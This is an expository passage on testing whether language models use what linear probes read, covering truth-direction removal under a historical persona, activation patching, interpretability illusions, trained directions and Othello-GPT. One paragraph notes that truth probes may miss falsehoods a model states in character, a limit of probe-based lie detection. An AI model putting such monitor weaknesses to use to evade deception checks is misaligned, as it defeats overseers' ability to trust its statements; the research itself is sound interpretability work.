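Marks and Tegmark showed that steering with a truth direction can change a model's answers, which makes truth probes a natural case for a removal test. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models accepted between 41% and 89% of the false statements that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without it. The truth probes also scored these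 statements as more true with the persona.

If the model computed its answer from what the probe reads, removing the truth directions should have stopped most of this change, but it reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%. For example, if the persona raised acceptance from 5% to 65%, the largest reduction would leave it at about 57%. A truth probe at the answer's position correlated at 0.82–0.94 with the model's answer but accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning, rather than a prompt, produced the persona.

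Ghosh concludes that the persona changes some other feature at the position of the answer, and that this feature determines what the model says. On this account, the probe's score and the answer correlate so strongly because the persona changes both, but the change in the score doesn't cause the change in the answer. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect and less certain about the mechanism.

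Two other explanations fit the same numbers. One is that the model has a backup route. It may hold several versions of "this speaker would call the statement true" at different positions, and the removal may have missed some of them. Later layers can also rebuild a missing feature from others, which researchers call self-repair. To test for a backup route, one could remove the property from every layer in turn, a method Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. It recalculates the removal at each layer to catch anything the model has rebuilt. If the persona's effect survived, a backup route would be much less likely.

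The other explanation is that the model encodes the relevant information nonlinearly. Suppose h₁ is 1 for statements that are true today and −1 for false ones, and h₂ is 1 for a modern speaker and −1 for one who would disagree with modern opinion. The speaker accepts a statement when h₁h₂ = 1. If all four combinations are equally common, accepted and rejected statements have the same average activation, (0, 0). By the theorem, no linear probe does better than guessing, and LEACE would remove nothing. A later MLP could still compute the product. If a nonlinear probe still predicted the answer after the removal, that would support this explanation, though a powerful probe might compute something the model never does.

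For lie detection, how a truth probe's score changes matters more than whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. If the score rises when a model playing a character states a falsehood, the probe will miss that falsehood either way. Such a rise is better evidence that the probe reads what the speaker would assert than that it reads factual truth.

### Activation patching

Removing what the probe reads produces activations that may never occur naturally. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with a real one from another input. Researchers run the model on a source input and save an activation, then run it on a target input and insert the saved activation at the same layer and position. If the output moves towards the source's output, something in that activation affects the answer.

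Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probes in a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, processes them as tokens, and reads its answer from an extra token called CLS. They trained a 12-layer model to count one to ten black shapes, which it did perfectly. For patching, the source image might contain two shapes, A and B, and the target image only A.

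In early layers, copying B's activation into the empty space in the target changed the count from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying A's activation also changed the count from 1 to 2, which is more surprising because A is in both images. By then, A's activation must depend on what else is in the image. The table compares these effects with how well linear probes could read the count.

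| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy | Effect of patching on the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Middle | Low but rising | Changes it |
| Shape | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Rises above 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | High | Changes it |

The probe thus reads the count from the shape tokens most accurately after they have stopped affecting the answer, and poorly while they still affect it. This is partly due to the architecture, because the model computes its answer from the CLS token alone. After the last attention step, nothing at a shape's position can affect the answer, however clearly it encodes the count.

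Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still writing new information from the shapes into the CLS token. If so, later layers overwrite the patch, since the shape tokens in the target run still correspond to one shape. The failed patch therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the count already stored in the CLS token. The model may add that count to the later information or discard it. Finding out would require patching the shape tokens at the same time.

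The count may have been "poorly decodable" because the probe had to choose among ten counts after training on about 750 images, while the patch only had to move the model's count from 1 to 2. A rough signal that there are more shapes elsewhere could be enough for the patch to work but not for the probe to identify the exact count. Huang and Chang's other examples support this reading: when the source had three shapes and the target had one, patching the shared shape raised the count to 2 but never to 3. So the middle layers probably contain an imprecise count that the model uses. The tests cover 20 pairs of images and one trained model, and Huang and Chang call their explanation preliminary.

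### Patching one direction

Patching a whole activation changes everything in it, so it can't show that the direction a probe found is the part that matters. For that, one replaces only the component along the direction. With v scaled to length 1,

h_new = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v

This more precise test can mislead. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in which patching a direction changes the output although the model doesn't use the information that the direction seems to carry. Suppose an activation is (x, z). The entry x is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read z, but z is always 0 on these inputs. Let v = (1, 1)/√2, the source be (1, 0) and the target (−1, 0). The formula gives

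h_new = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now z is 1 and the output changes. The direction v distinguishes the two classes because it contains x, which doesn't affect the output, and it affects the output because it contains z, which doesn't distinguish the classes.

Training a probe is unlikely to produce this v, because z doesn't help predict the concept. Searching for a direction that changes the output is more likely to produce it, because including z increases the direction's effect.

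Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because good explanations can also meet it. A small example makes their point plausible. Suppose later layers read x + z, and the concept again changes only x. The direction (1, 0) is then not an illusion, because the concept moves activations along it and this changes the output. But it is also the sum of (1, −1), which has no effect on x + z, and (0, 1), along which the concept never moves activations. Being able to split a direction into a part that later layers don't read and a part that the concept doesn't change therefore doesn't prove that the direction is an illusion.

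Patching the whole activation distinguishes the two examples. In the first, it gives (1, 0), and the output stays the same because z is still 0. In the second, it changes the output as much as patching the direction does. If patching a single direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, the patch has probably switched on something that was inactive. This check is easy to run and remains useful regardless of the replies and counter-replies.

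Arora, Jurafsky and Potts compared probe directions with trained interventions in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of grammatical tasks for the Pythia family of language models. The tasks use pairs of sentences that differ in one relevant respect, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. For each method, they patched its direction from one sentence into the other and measured how much the next-word prediction changed. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces the intended output, had larger effects than linear probes and the other methods. This is unsurprising, because it is the only one of these methods trained to produce the effect that the benchmark measures. The comparison still shows that a probe can detect a grammatical property well and miss a nearby direction with much more influence. A trained direction also needs its own control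 task, for the same reason that a trained probe does.

Researchers can also find influential directions without searching for a particular output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies such as Tokyo, Japan and Eastern Asia. They estimated how a small change in the activation for "Tokyo" alters the model's later activation for "Japan", and inverted this relationship to get a direction for "part of Japan". The table compares these directions with two simpler kinds in Llama 3.1 8B. An edit succeeded if it made the model prefer a different parent, such as France for Tokyo.

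| Source of the direction | Parent identified correctly | Successful edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average activation of each parent's members | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| The model's own computation | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The averages did worst at changing answers, although the theory of filters and patterns suggests they should beat a classifier. Edits in random directions, matched in size to the best method's edits, succeeded about 0.1% of the time, so edit size doesn't explain why the best method did better.

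Even the best directions had little influence in some models. For animals and other organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right parent 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues had kept only cases that the model could answer correctly, so it presumably retrieves the right parent in some way that these directions don't control.

### Othello-GPT

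Othello-GPT is the best-known case where a probe and an intervention agree. Li and colleagues trained this small transformer in 2022 to predict legal moves from records of games, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained nonlinear probes to read the state of each square from the activations, and edited the activations until a probe read a different board. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues later made the same kind of edit by moving the activation along a direction from their linear probes for "mine" and "yours".

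The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, which is stronger evidence than a shift in a single yes-or-no answer. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, so changing the owner of one piece makes some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the rest of the board. An edit that merely disturbed the model would be very unlikely to produce the right set of moves. Li and colleagues also edited activations to represent boards that can't arise in a legal game, and the predictions still matched the edited boards, so the model could not have been recalling similar games.

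Othello is also an unusually favourable case. The board determines exactly which moves are legal, so a model benefits from computing it when predicting them, and researchers know what should happen after every edit. They don't know this for edits to truth or deception. The nearest equivalent is to edit a supposed belief and check several answers that depend on it. Sakata and colleagues did something like this when they edited Llama 3.1 8B to place the town of Tiberias in Morocco instead of Israel. The model then also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia, although they had edited only the country. In their hardest test on locations, the edits changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%, so they were far less reliable than the edits in Othello-GPT.

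### What a positive or negative result supports

The same outcome can support quite different conclusions depending on the test.

| Test | If the output changes as predicted | If the output does not change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the property | The output depends on something in the removed directions. Random and restored-label controls make the property, or a close correlate, the likely cause. | The output doesn't need the linear form of the property at this place. A copy elsewhere or a nonlinear form may still matter. |
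| Adding the probe direction | The model can respond to this direction, but may not rely on it for ordinary inputs. | This direction is not enough at this strength. The property may need another condition, or have its effect along another direction. |
| Patching a whole activation | Some difference between the two inputs matters at this place, but it need not be the property. | The activation is not enough to change the output by itself. Later layers may ignore it, or overwrite it from elsewhere. |
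| Patching one direction | The direction carries a difference the model uses, provided that patching the whole activation has a comparable effect. | Any difference that matters lies along other directions or at other places. |
| Training a direction to change the output | Some direction gives control. A control task has to show that the search could not have produced any output at all. | A single direction probably can't control the output here, if the search was thorough. |

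If removing a property from a model's activations doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may not use the property, or the removal may have failed. A negative result is most convincing when the same procedure has already changed the behavior of a model that researchers know uses the property.
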